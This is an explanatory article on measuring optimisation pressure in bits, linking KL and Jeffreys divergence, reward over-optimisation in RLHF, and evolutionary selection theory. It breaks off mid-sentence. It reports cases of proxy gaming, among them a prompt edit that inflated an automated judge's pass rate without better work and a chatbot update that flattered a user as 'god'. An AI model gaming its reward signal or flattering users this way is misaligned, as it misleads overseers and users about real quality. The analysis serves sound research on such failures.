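# Measuring optimisation pressure in bits: KL divergence, Jeffreys divergence and reward over-optimisation

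## Imperfect rewards and the distance between two distributions

In machine learning, optimisation pressure informally means how hard a training or selection procedure has pushed a system towards a high score. For language models, researchers usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's outputs before and after the procedure and is expressed in bits or a closely related unit, the nat. Biologists face a similar task when they measure how strongly natural selection has shifted the frequencies of types in a population, and their mathematics leads to a related quantity, the Jeffreys divergence.

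The number matters because the scores that developers can compute are imperfect stand-ins for what they want. A model optimised far enough towards an imperfect score can get worse at what the score was supposed to track. With a reliable measure of optimisation pressure, developers might know when to stop.

### Language models, reward models and two ways to optimise

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible answer. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. When prompted, the model draws one answer at random from this distribution, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. Here p₀ is the policy of the base model, meaning the model before the optimisation of interest, and p₁ is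 the policy afterwards. A base model in this sense has usually already learned to imitate answers written by people.

Imitation requires someone to write good answers, but people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as one motive for the technique, usually called RLHF, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example from the survey, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

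Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. The model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r. Under the standard Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no special meaning.

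Developers can use a reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for diverging from p₀. Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods shift probability from some answers to others, and both use a computable proxy reward in place of the true reward it is meant to track.

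### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In a discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, as Lambert recounts in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with exams in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Marks normally correlate with knowledge, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge.

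A reward model is trained on annotators' judgements of a limited set of answers and has to extrapolate to others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate, because it changes which answers the language model gives. Selecting for high scores also favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

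*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a toy example with three possible answers. The base model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious component that favours the rare answer enough to give it the highest score. The proxy looks sound on typical outputs because the better of the two common answers scores higher than the other. If the model is optimised until it gives only the top-scoring answer, average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40. A developer who had checked the proxy on samples from the base model would have seen that answer about once in every fifty.

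The errors need not be rare or far from what the base model already does, though. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby scoring flaw. The paper describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

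Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy so far that the true reward lags behind it and eventually falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert stresses that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old, so testing it on held-out prompts with the same reward model would not reveal the problem. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the chatbot warmly endorsed a user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet".

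Writers disagree about where over-optimisation begins. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term only for the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. That definition would exclude the training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models with a proxy built on surface features of the text. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. *Better Call Reward* counts this gap as over-optimisation even though the true reward did not fall.

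The disagreement affects what a gauge would have to measure. It could measure the gap between proxy and true reward, or the drop in true reward from its peak. The gap depends on the units and zero point of the two scores, so they must be put on a common scale before the gap can be compared across reward models. The drop doesn't depend on the zero point, but it can be measured only after true reward has peaked.

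Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward peak and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small simulated environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), drew pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled the proxies, many of which they made by blending the true reward with another random one, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens with language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did see it happen with language models when they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

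### KL divergence and Jeffreys divergence

For each possible output, let w = p₁/p₀ be the density ratio, the factor by which optimisation has multiplied that output's probability. The KL divergence from before to after is

D(p₁‖p₀) = Σ p₁ log(p₁/p₀),

with the sum running over all outputs. It is the average of log w over outputs drawn from the new policy. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is about 1.443 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly use nats, so a model that has moved "10 nats" has moved about 14.4 bits.

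Baez and Pollard (2016), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret KL divergence as the information gained when moving from one hypothesis to another. Someone who believes a coin is fair and then learns that it landed heads gains one bit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an interpretation closer to optimisation. If a procedure keeps drawing from the base model until an output lands in some acceptable set, the KL divergence in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands there. A filter that passes one output in eight applies three bits.

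Exchanging the two distributions gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction,

D(p₀‖p₁) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁),

which is the average of −log w over outputs drawn before selection. The two directions generally differ, and neither satisfies the triangle inequality, so "distance" is a loose word for either. The names are treacherous too. Machine-learning papers often call D(p₁‖p₀) the "reverse" KL, whereas Wahi calls the same expression "forward" KL. Only the order of the arguments is safe.

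The Jeffreys divergence J adds the two directions together. Because log(p₀/p₁) is −log w, the sum simplifies to

J = D(p₁‖p₀) + D(p₀‖p₁) = Σ (p₁ − p₀) log w,

a formula that *Different informational characteristics of cubic transmuted distributions* (2022) traces to a 1946 paper by Harold Jeffreys. In words, J is the mean of log w after selection minus its mean before. A biologist, for whom w is relative fitness, would call that the change in mean log fitness. Some writers halve the sum, among them *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014), so a quoted Jeffreys divergence may need doubling before it agrees with the formula above.

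For example, a model might give two answers, A and B, equally often before optimisation, and A three times out of four afterwards.

| Answer | p₀ | p₁ | w | log₂ w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 |

Weighting the last column by p₁ gives D(p₁‖p₀) = 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits. Weighting it by p₀ and changing the sign gives D(p₀‖p₁) = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.585 = 0.21 bits. Their sum is J = 0.40 bits, or 0.27 nats.

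The two directions nearly agree here because the shift is mild. If the same model shifts to 99% A and 1% B, D(p₁‖p₀) is 0.92 bits while D(p₀‖p₁) is 2.33. If B disappears, D(p₁‖p₀) is exactly one bit, but D(p₀‖p₁) and J become infinite. The one-in-eight filter above has an infinite Jeffreys divergence for the same reason. *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010) describes this unboundedness as the motive for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite.

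A real language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so researchers compute the divergence prompt by prompt and report the average.

### What "optimisation pressure" can mean

The phrase "optimisation pressure" covers at least three quantities, and papers switch between them. Aouad and colleagues call the permitted KL divergence "optimization effort" in one place and "optimization pressure" in another. Karwowski and colleagues define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), where α is the strength of the regularisation that constrains the policy, so it is a setting of the training procedure.

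Optimisation pressure can mean how far the distribution moved, which KL and Jeffreys divergence both measure. In its post, OpenAI treats the KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done", but warns that "not all nats are equal". Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, and that small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

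Another possible measure of the quantity of optimisation is the rise in the proxy score, which Gao and colleagues reasonably suggest because the procedure optimises that score directly. However, the score's scale is arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) avoids this problem by using only the ranking of outcomes. It takes the probability of doing at least as well by chance and expresses its improbability in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, which counts as two bits.

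These bits differ from those of the KL divergence. In the two-answer example, suppose the proxy ranks A above B. A random choice is as good as A half the time, so A scores one bit and B scores zero. Optimisation raises the average score of the model's answers by 0.25 bits, from 0.5 to 0.75, while the KL divergence is 0.19 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also requires the ranking, which the KL divergence does not.

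The phrase can also mean how much effort somebody spent, in samples, training steps or computing time. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave good examples where effort and bits don't match. An AI whose goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can achieve only about one bit of optimisation, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds vast infrastructure to make sure the coin is gone. A few lines of code, however, can print ten million alternating zeros and ones. Only two strings of that length qualify, so printing one counts as 9,999,999 bits, far more than writing a pleasant song in the same space. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only to a searcher who sees the pattern, and that someone trying strings at random would find it the harder target. The reply seems right, but it means that effort depends on the searcher and so can't be determined by comparing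 two policies. Prompt editing shows a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does little.

None of the three is the same as over-optimisation, which depends on the true reward, so it is unclear whether a number computed only from p₀ and p₁ can show how much over-optimisation has occurred. In the two-answer example, the model has moved 0.19 bits whether people prefer A or B. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, the two rank all answers alike, and selecting for the proxy does no harm however many bits of selection are applied. However, Gao and colleagues found that for any one optimisation method, the gold reward follows clean trends when plotted against KL divergence. The bits may therefore be informative once the method, the base model and the proxy are known, even if they mean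 little on their own.

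## How evolutionary theory measures a selection step

In a population whose members copy themselves, the density ratio w is the number of offspring a type leaves divided by the population average. Biologists have worked out the consequences, and much of their work is arithmetic that holds for any selection step, including training, where nothing reproduces.

### The replicator equation and the Price equation

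Suppose each individual of a given type leaves W offspring, all of the same type. If the type had a share p₀ of the population before reproduction, its share afterwards is

p₁ = p₀ · W/W̄,

where W̄ = Σ p₀W is the population's mean fitness. This is the discrete replicator equation. Types with more offspring than average gain share and the others lose it. Absolute numbers don't matter, because doubling every type's offspring would double W and W̄ together and leave p₁ unchanged. The ratio W/W̄ is relative fitness. It equals p₁/p₀, so it is the density ratio w, and its average over the population before selection is always one.

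Baez and Pollard point out that a type with an initial share of zero stays at zero, so the equation cannot describe mutation. This limitation matters less for a language model, which normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

The replicator equation describes shares. To find out what happens to an average, such as mean body weight, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be a type's trait value and z′ the average value among its offspring. The change in the population average is

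Δz̄ = Σ p₁z′ − Σ p₀z.

Subtracting and adding Σ p₁z separates this into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (p₁ − p₀)z + Σ p₁(z′ − z).

In the first part, trait values stay fixed and only the shares move. Since p₁ − p₀ = p₀(w − 1) and w averages one, this part is the covariance of w and z in the population before selection. In the second part, the trait values themselves change between parent and offspring. With Δz = z′ − z and E for the average over p₀, the whole becomes

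Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

the form in which Frank (2018) presents the Price equation in *The Price Equation Program*.

For example, half the animals in a population might weigh 10 kg each and leave three offspring each, while the other half weigh 6 kg and leave one. The heavy type's share rises to 75%, which lifts the average weight from 8 to 9 kg. If a bad summer leaves all the young 1 kg lighter than their parents, the second term is −1 kg and the average stays at 8 kg. Selection was just as strong in this case, but it can't be detected from the average alone.

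The equation is an identity, so it holds for any trait and any pattern of reproduction, but it can't predict anything without the fitnesses. If the trait is fitness itself, selection raises mean fitness by Var(W)/W̄, a result close to what the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, the variance is 1 and the mean is 2, so mean fitness rises by 0.5, to 2.5. In units of relative fitness, the rise is Var(w), which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence between p₁ and p₀.

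### Frank's identity

The Jeffreys divergence appears when the trait is the logarithm of fitness. Frank (2012) derives the result in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, and it takes only a few lines. Write m = log W. Rearranging the replicator equation gives W = W̄ · p₁/p₀, and therefore

m = log W̄ + log(p₁/p₀).

With each type's fitness fixed, the second term of the Price equation is zero, and the change in mean log fitness is

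Δm̄ = Σ (p₁ − p₀)m.

Substituting the expression for m gives

Δm̄ = log W̄ · Σ (p₁ − p₀) + Σ (p₁ − p₀) log(p₁/p₀).

The shares add up to one before selection and after it, so the changes in share add up to zero and the term with log W̄ disappears. What remains is

Δm̄ = Σ (p₁ − p₀) log(p₁/p₀) = J.

The two-answer example from the previous section fits this scheme if A and B are types with fitnesses 3 and 1. Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and the shares go from 50/50 to 75/25. Selection raises mean log₂ fitness from 0.5 × log₂ 3 = 0.79 to 0.75 × log₂ 3 = 1.19. The difference is 0.25 × log₂ 3 = 0.40 bits, which equals the value of J computed earlier.

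In the same example, each KL divergence is the gap between mean log fitness and the log of mean fitness, log W̄ = log₂ 2 = 1. Before selection, mean log fitness is 0.21 bits below log W̄, which is D(p₀‖p₁). After selection, it is 0.19 bits above, which is D(p₁‖p₀). This is true in general, because log w = log W − log W̄. The KL divergence that machine-learning papers report, D(p₁‖p₀), therefore covers only the part of the rise in mean log fitness above log W̄ and leaves out how far below it the population began.

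### Frank's case for J over KL

Frank calls the Jeffreys divergence, J, the only correct divergence for models of selection. His main reason is that fitness is relative. A type that doubles its share in one generation and triples it in the next has grown sixfold, so growth factors multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On the linear scale, the change caused by selection is the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence approaches J when changes are small, but Frank warns that this doesn't make it the natural measure of large changes.

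Frank also wants to connect selection to information theory. A code designed for the new population uses log₂(p₁/p₀) fewer bits for a type than a code designed for the old one. Averaging this saving over the new population gives D(p₁‖p₀), and summing it weighted by each type's change in share gives J. Frank interprets the rise in mean log fitness as information that the population has accumulated about its environment, and he thinks evolutionary theory "has it backwards" when it expresses selection through variances and covariances. He concedes that both interpretations fit the mathematics equally well.

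The argument from relative fitness is sound, but it shows only that J is the right measure of the change in mean log fitness. For mean offspring numbers, the same Price equation gives the chi-squared divergence. The number of bits an outdated code wastes on the new population is the KL divergence.

"Information" is also a questionable word for J. Frank points out that J is the same in both directions, because exchanging p₀ and p₁ reverses the signs of both p₁ − p₀ and log(p₁/p₀). A population that goes from 50/50 to 99/1 gains 3.25 bits by this measure. If the environment then favours the other type strongly enough to restore 50/50 in one step, the population gains another 3.25 bits, although it is back where it started. The KL divergence differs between the two steps. J makes sense as a measure of how strongly selection acted in each step, but it is an odd measure of the information the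 population now holds.

J becomes infinite when a type disappears, which is a further drawback in biology. This happens even when selection removes a lethal mutation carried by one individual in a million, although the KL divergence is then only 0.0000014 bits.

### Weak selection

For small steps the choice between the measures hardly matters. Let w = 1 + a, where a is small and averages zero over p₀. In natural logarithms, log w is approximately a − a²/2, so

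D(p₀‖p₁) = −E(log w) ≈ E(a²)/2,

D(p₁‖p₀) = E(w log w) ≈ E(a²)/2.

In nats, the KL divergence is about the same in both directions, and the sum of the two, J, is approximately E(a²), the variance of relative fitness. To the same accuracy, J is also the variance of log fitness, and the KL divergence is about half that variance. In bits, J is about 0.69 times the variance of log₂ fitness.

For three shifts that start from 50/50, the exact values in nats are as follows.

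| Shares after selection | J | D(p₁‖p₀) | Variance of log fitness | Variance of relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 |
| 75/25 | 0.275 | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| 99/1 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 5.28 | 0.96 |

At 51/49 the approximation is almost perfect. At 75/25, where one type is three times as fit as the other, J is still only 2.1 times the KL divergence. At 99/1 the ratio is 3.5, and neither variance is a useful substitute for J.

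Frank reaches the same limit through Fisher information, which measures how sharply a distribution changes as one of its parameters moves. In one of his examples, selection shifts the mean of a normally distributed trait by Δμ and leaves the variance v unchanged. Mean log fitness then rises by Δμ²/v, so a shift of one standard deviation raises it by one nat. Frank presents the formula as an approximation for small changes, but in this case it is exact for shifts of any size, and the KL divergence is exactly half the rise in mean log fitness. A normal population shifts in this way when fitness rises exponentially with the trait, and a KL penalty in training leads to the same kind of exponential weighting. A J twice as large as the KL divergence therefore does not prove that selection was weak.

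### Does mean fitness have to stay constant?

In *Does "Information" Provide a Compelling Framework for a Theory of Natural Selection?* (*Philosophy of Science*), Sarkar (2014) objected that Frank's identity holds only if the population's mean fitness is constant, which would mean that there is no selection. If this were correct, J would fail to measure selection whenever it occurred.

The derivation needs no such condition. Mean fitness appears in it only once, as log W̄ multiplied by the sum of the changes in share. That sum is always zero, so the term drops out whatever the current or later value of W̄. In the worked example, mean fitness rises from 2 to 2.5, and the identity still gives the correct 0.40 bits. Crawford (2015), in *Sarkar on Frank*, likewise concludes that the main argument depends on a mathematical error.

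A related objection does succeed if it concerns the total change in mean log fitness, because J is only the part due to selection. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank (2017) uses relative fitness and recomputes it in every generation. Suppose the offspring numbers stay at 3 and 1 for a second generation, and A's share rises from 75% to 90%. Mean log₂ relative fitness was −0.21 in the first generation and is −0.13 in the second, a rise of 0.07 bits. This is 0.32 bits less than J because the mean offspring number has risen from 2 to 2.5, which lowers every type's log relative fitness by log₂(2.5/2). Frank's expression for the total change is D(p₀‖p₁) − D(p₁‖p₂), where p₂ is the distribution after the second generation. For log relative fitness, with offspring numbers fixed, J equals the total change only if mean fitness stays constant, as Sarkar's condition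 requires.

The number of offspring each type leaves may also change. If the environment changes right after the first step so that A leaves one offspring and B three, mean log₂ fitness drops from 0.79 to 0.40. Selection contributed +0.40 bits and the change in the environment −0.79. The types themselves can also cause such a change. In a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, so selection makes a positive contribution in every generation while mean fitness falls. Frank's 2012 paper gives sex ratios as another example. When selection favours producing daughters, daughters become more common and the advantage of producing them shrinks. At equilibrium, the loss from changing fitnesses exactly cancels J, the gain from selection.

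Crawford also replies to two lesser complaints, that a central equation in Frank's account is dynamically insufficient and that the account merely rewrites familiar results with less intuitive parameters. Both have some merit. J alone does not determine the next generation, or even which type gained, since a shift from 50/50 to 75/25 gives the same J as a shift to 25/75. The identity is an accounting relation, and its contribution is to give J an exact meaning.

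### Three reference points for KL divergence

Evolutionary biologists use the KL divergence to compare a population's current distribution with at least three others. McGee (2021), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, defines a population's information gain as the divergence of its current distribution from its starting distribution. A second measure is the divergence from the previous generation. A third is the divergence of a stable end state q from the current population p, D(q‖p), which McGee calls potential information and Baez and Pollard describe as what the population has "left to learn".

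They differ in the running example. With fitnesses fixed at 3 and 1, the population ends up consisting entirely of A. The values below are in bits.

| Generation | Share of A | KL from the start | KL from the previous generation | J from the previous generation | KL to the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
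| 3 | 96.4% | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Over three generations, the per-generation KL divergences sum to 0.34 bits, but the final population's KL divergence from the starting population is 0.78 bits. The J values sum to 0.74 bits, which is the total rise in the mean log of per-generation fitness. Treating the three generations as a single step gives a J of 2.21 bits, three times as much, because fitness over the whole period is 27 against 1 and its logarithm is three times as large. Anyone reporting a figure in bits therefore needs to state where each step begins. For a trained language model, researchers usually report the KL divergence from the base model, which is a divergence from the start.

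McGee proves that the KL divergence from one generation to the next cannot exceed the drop in expected fitness loss. Fitness loss is the amount by which a type's log fitness falls below that of the best type. When all individuals face the same conditions, the drop equals J, and the inequality follows directly from the definitions because J is the KL divergence plus a non-negative term.

The divergence to the end state behaves most predictably. Baez and Pollard derive its rate of change under the continuous-time version of the replicator equation, a result they credit to a 2009 paper by Marc Harper, who in turn traced it to earlier work. With f for each type's growth rate,

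d/dt D(q‖p) = Σ f · (p − q).

The right-hand side is the mean growth rate of the current population minus the mean growth rate that a population with composition q would have under the same conditions. The divergence cannot increase as long as the population with composition q would grow at least as fast. Baez and Pollard call q "dominant" if this holds for every possible population, and they show that this condition differs from John Maynard Smith's better-known definition of an evolutionarily stable state, which only requires a population to resist small invasions.

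The divergence from the start has no such regularity. McGee simulated a population playing rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. The population first swung heavily towards scissors, then spiralled in to a balanced end state. Its divergence from the start, or information gain, rose above its final value and then fell back, so it was a poor measure of progress even though the end state was known.

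### Kimura's load

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used the term "cost of selection" for what a population loses by reaching the end state gradually. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) review its history in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*. In 1961 Motoo Kimura connected the cost to information. He compared a population in which a favourable type is still spreading with one in which every member already has it. The first grows more slowly until the spread is complete, and Kimura called the accumulated shortfall in growth the substitution load.

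The replicator equation shows why the load is related to bits. In each generation the share of the best type grows by the factor W*/W̄, where W* is that type's fitness. By the time the share has risen from its initial value to one, the product of these factors must be one divided by the initial share. The load, which is the summed shortfall of log W̄ below log W*, is therefore minus the logarithm of the initial share. In the running example the factors are 1.5, 1.2, 1.07 and so on, and their product approaches 2, so the load is one bit. The population ends up half as large as it would have been if all its founders had been of type A. The KL divergence from the start also approaches one bit. Neither total depends on the strength of selection. With fitnesses of 1.01 and 1, type A would take much longer to spread, but both totals would still approach one bit.

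McGee's dissertation defines the load using the average of log fitness, whereas this calculation uses the log of average fitness. The difference matters when selection is as strong as in the example, where the load summed from the first generation is 1.43 bits under the dissertation's definition. The two definitions agree when growth is continuous, as it practically is in a large bacterial culture.

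Kimura measures this "cost" against a population that was perfectly adapted from the outset. McGee and colleagues quote Joseph Felsenstein's remark that the cost arises because "natural selection is less efficient than divine intervention". Critics objected to the word because populations with beneficial mutations are better off evolving than not, which is true but does not conflict with Kimura's comparison.

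According to the same review, Robert Worden later extended Kimura's result to a speed limit on evolution. He started from a uniform population and measured information gain by how concentrated the population became on the favoured types. He showed that this gain cannot exceed the cumulative selection pressure, measured on a logarithmic scale, even with sexual reproduction and fitnesses that vary over time.

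### Drift

So far every change in share has been due to selection, but in a finite population shares also change by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. If five of ten individuals are of type A and, by chance, seven of the next ten are, the KL divergence from the starting shares is 0.12 bits without any selection. Drift can also carry a type from 50% to 100%, a divergence of one bit.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, deal with this by changing the baseline. They measure the KL divergence between the distribution of genotype frequencies that a randomly evolving population might have and the distribution it would have under neutral evolution, without selection. Changes in frequency that drift alone would have produced then contribute nothing. They show that this population-level information is an upper limit on how precisely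 selection can specify genotypes and phenotypes, and they relate its accumulation to genetic load and the variance of relative fitness.

Training has a similar complication, because divergence from the base model includes changes that, as Gao and colleagues observed, raise neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A neutral baseline would be the policy that training would have produced if the reward had carried no information, which is harder to establish than the base model's distribution.

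### The E. coli test and the regret bound

Kimura's relation had not been measured directly before McGee's experiments, which the 2021 dissertation describes. McGee used four strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that differed in one gene and grew at different rates. The fastest strain carried a green fluorescent marker and the other three a red one. McGee ran nine competitions, pairing the fastest strain with each of the others and starting the fastest at about 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the population. The predicted final totals were therefore about three, two and one bits. The competitions ran for 36 hours, with fresh medium to keep the bacteria growing exponentially, and a flow cytometer counted the two colours every four hours.

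The fastest strain approached 100% of the population in all nine competitions, but load and information gain did not match as predicted. In the competition that the dissertation presents in detail, load did not always exceed information gain and did not converge to it. The mismatch arose because Kimura's formula assumes a fixed best growth rate, but growth rates fluctuated from one interval to the next, even under careful laboratory control. When McGee instead used the fastest strain's growth rate in each interval, load exceeded information gain throughout and the two converged in all nine competitions.

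The 2026 paper describes Kimura's model as inconsistent with the experiments, which is correct for the model with constant fitness. However, the repaired relation is close to an accounting identity. If the fastest strain outgrows the population by some factor in an interval, its share grows by the same factor, so the shortfalls must sum to the change in the logarithm of that share. The good fit mainly shows that the counts were accurate and that the fastest strain stayed the fastest.

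When different types are best at different times, even a perfectly adapted population has a load, because no fixed composition suits every environment. McGee and colleagues therefore replace load with regret, a concept from computational learning theory. Regret is the difference between the growth a lineage achieved and what it would have achieved with the best fixed composition, chosen in hindsight for the same sequence of environments. Their central result is that information gain cannot exceed regret, however the environment changes, including when the population itself causes the change.

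If everyone faces the same conditions within each generation, the bound has a short proof. The ratio of a type's current share to its starting share is the product of its fitnesses over all the generations so far, divided by the lineage's total growth. Regret relative to the best single type is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. Information gain is the average of the logarithms of these ratios over the current population, so it cannot exceed regret, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

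The proof also shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the best type grows from one in a million of the population to one in a thousand. The regret so far is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, but the KL divergence from the starting population is only 0.0085 bits, because other types still make up 99.9% of the population and their shares have barely changed relative to one another. Regret and KL divergence converge only as the best type takes over.

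McGee and colleagues also compare selection with other ways of updating a population. "Follow the leader" is a learning rule that puts all the weight on the type with the best record so far. In a constant environment it has less regret than selection because it switches to the best type after one round. In a changing environment it can be badly wrong repeatedly, while selection keeps some of every type and has a better worst-case guarantee. The dissertation's model leaves out recombination, and McGee acknowledges that sexual reproduction might let populations gain information faster than the limit set by the regret bound.

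## What a KL penalty does and what a KL budget buys

Developers who train a language model with a KL penalty choose the proxy reward and the strength of the penalty, which together determine the equivalent of fitness. In nature, the environment determines fitness, the number of offspring each type leaves.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

The aim is to find the policy p that maximises

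Eₚ(r) − β · D(p‖p₀),

where Eₚ(r) is the average proxy reward of answers drawn from p. The positive number β is a price: every nat of divergence from the base model costs β points of reward. Without such a price, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey, a policy may drift far from the base model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Some papers write 1/β where this formula has β, so a large β can also mean a weak penalty.

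The optimum is the exponential tilt,

p₁ = p₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀ exp(r/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no other policy does as well, take logarithms, which gives r = β log(p₁/p₀) + β log Z, and substitute this for r in the objective. For any policy p, the result is

Eₚ(r) − β · D(p‖p₀) = β log Z − β · D(p‖p₁).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if p is the tilt and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · D(p‖p₁). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and uses the shortfall as its measure of regret.

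In the earlier two-answer example, raising A from 50% to 75% is a tilt if A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and β is 0.91. The objective is 0.63 for the tilt, 0.50 for the base model and 0.37 for a policy that always answers A. The last policy earns an average reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 0.69 nats incurs a penalty of 0.63.

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

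### One replicator step

The tilt is the replicator equation, p₁ = p₀ · W/W̄, where an answer's fitness W is exp(r/β) and the mean fitness W̄ is Z. The log fitness is therefore r/β.

Weakening the penalty has the same effect as running selection for longer. Halving β squares every fitness, just as adding a second generation of selection would. In general, n generations at penalty β produce the same policy as one step at β/n.

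The same formula can also be read as Bayesian updating. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the discrete replicator equation term by term with Bayes' rule. The old population is the prior, fitness is the likelihood of the evidence and mean fitness is the normalising constant. In this reading, the base model is a prior and a high reward is evidence in favour of an answer. The match is purely formal and does not show that the reward is good evidence.

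The link to selection also holds for algorithms that take many small steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a KL-penalised update becomes the continuous-time replicator equation as the step size shrinks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, and the paper describes it as "pure selection" when the rewards contain no noise.

### The proxy gain equals β·J

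Frank's identity states that selection raises mean log fitness by J. Here log fitness is r/β, so multiplying both sides by β gives

E₁(r) − E₀(r) = β · J,

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over the tilted policy and the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved this for language models without citing Frank. In their proof, Z drops out for the same reason as mean fitness does in Frank's.

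J is the proxy gain divided by β. If β is 0.1 and training raises the proxy by two points, J is 20 nats. Multiplying all the rewards and β by ten leaves both the policy and J unchanged, so J does not depend on the reward's arbitrary scale. However, J adds no information for someone who already knows β and the proxy gain, and it contains none about the true reward.

The two halves of J, each multiplied by β, make up the proxy gain. The penalty subtracts β · D(p₁‖p₀) from that gain, and the remaining β · D(p₀‖p₁) is the net improvement in the objective. In the two-answer example, the average reward rises by 0.25 and the penalty subtracts 0.12, leaving a net improvement of 0.13. The identity also holds when averaged over prompts, as long as β is the same for all of them.

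The gain is guaranteed to equal β · J only when the policy is the optimal tilt for β. A policy might reword its answers in ways that the reward model ignores, so that J is positive but the gain is zero. The filter that passes one output in eight has an infinite J, but its gain may be small. β · J can also underestimate the gain. If a training run stops at a milder tilt that would be optimal at twice the actual β, the gain is twice β · J.

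There are several reasons to expect trained models to miss the exact tilt:

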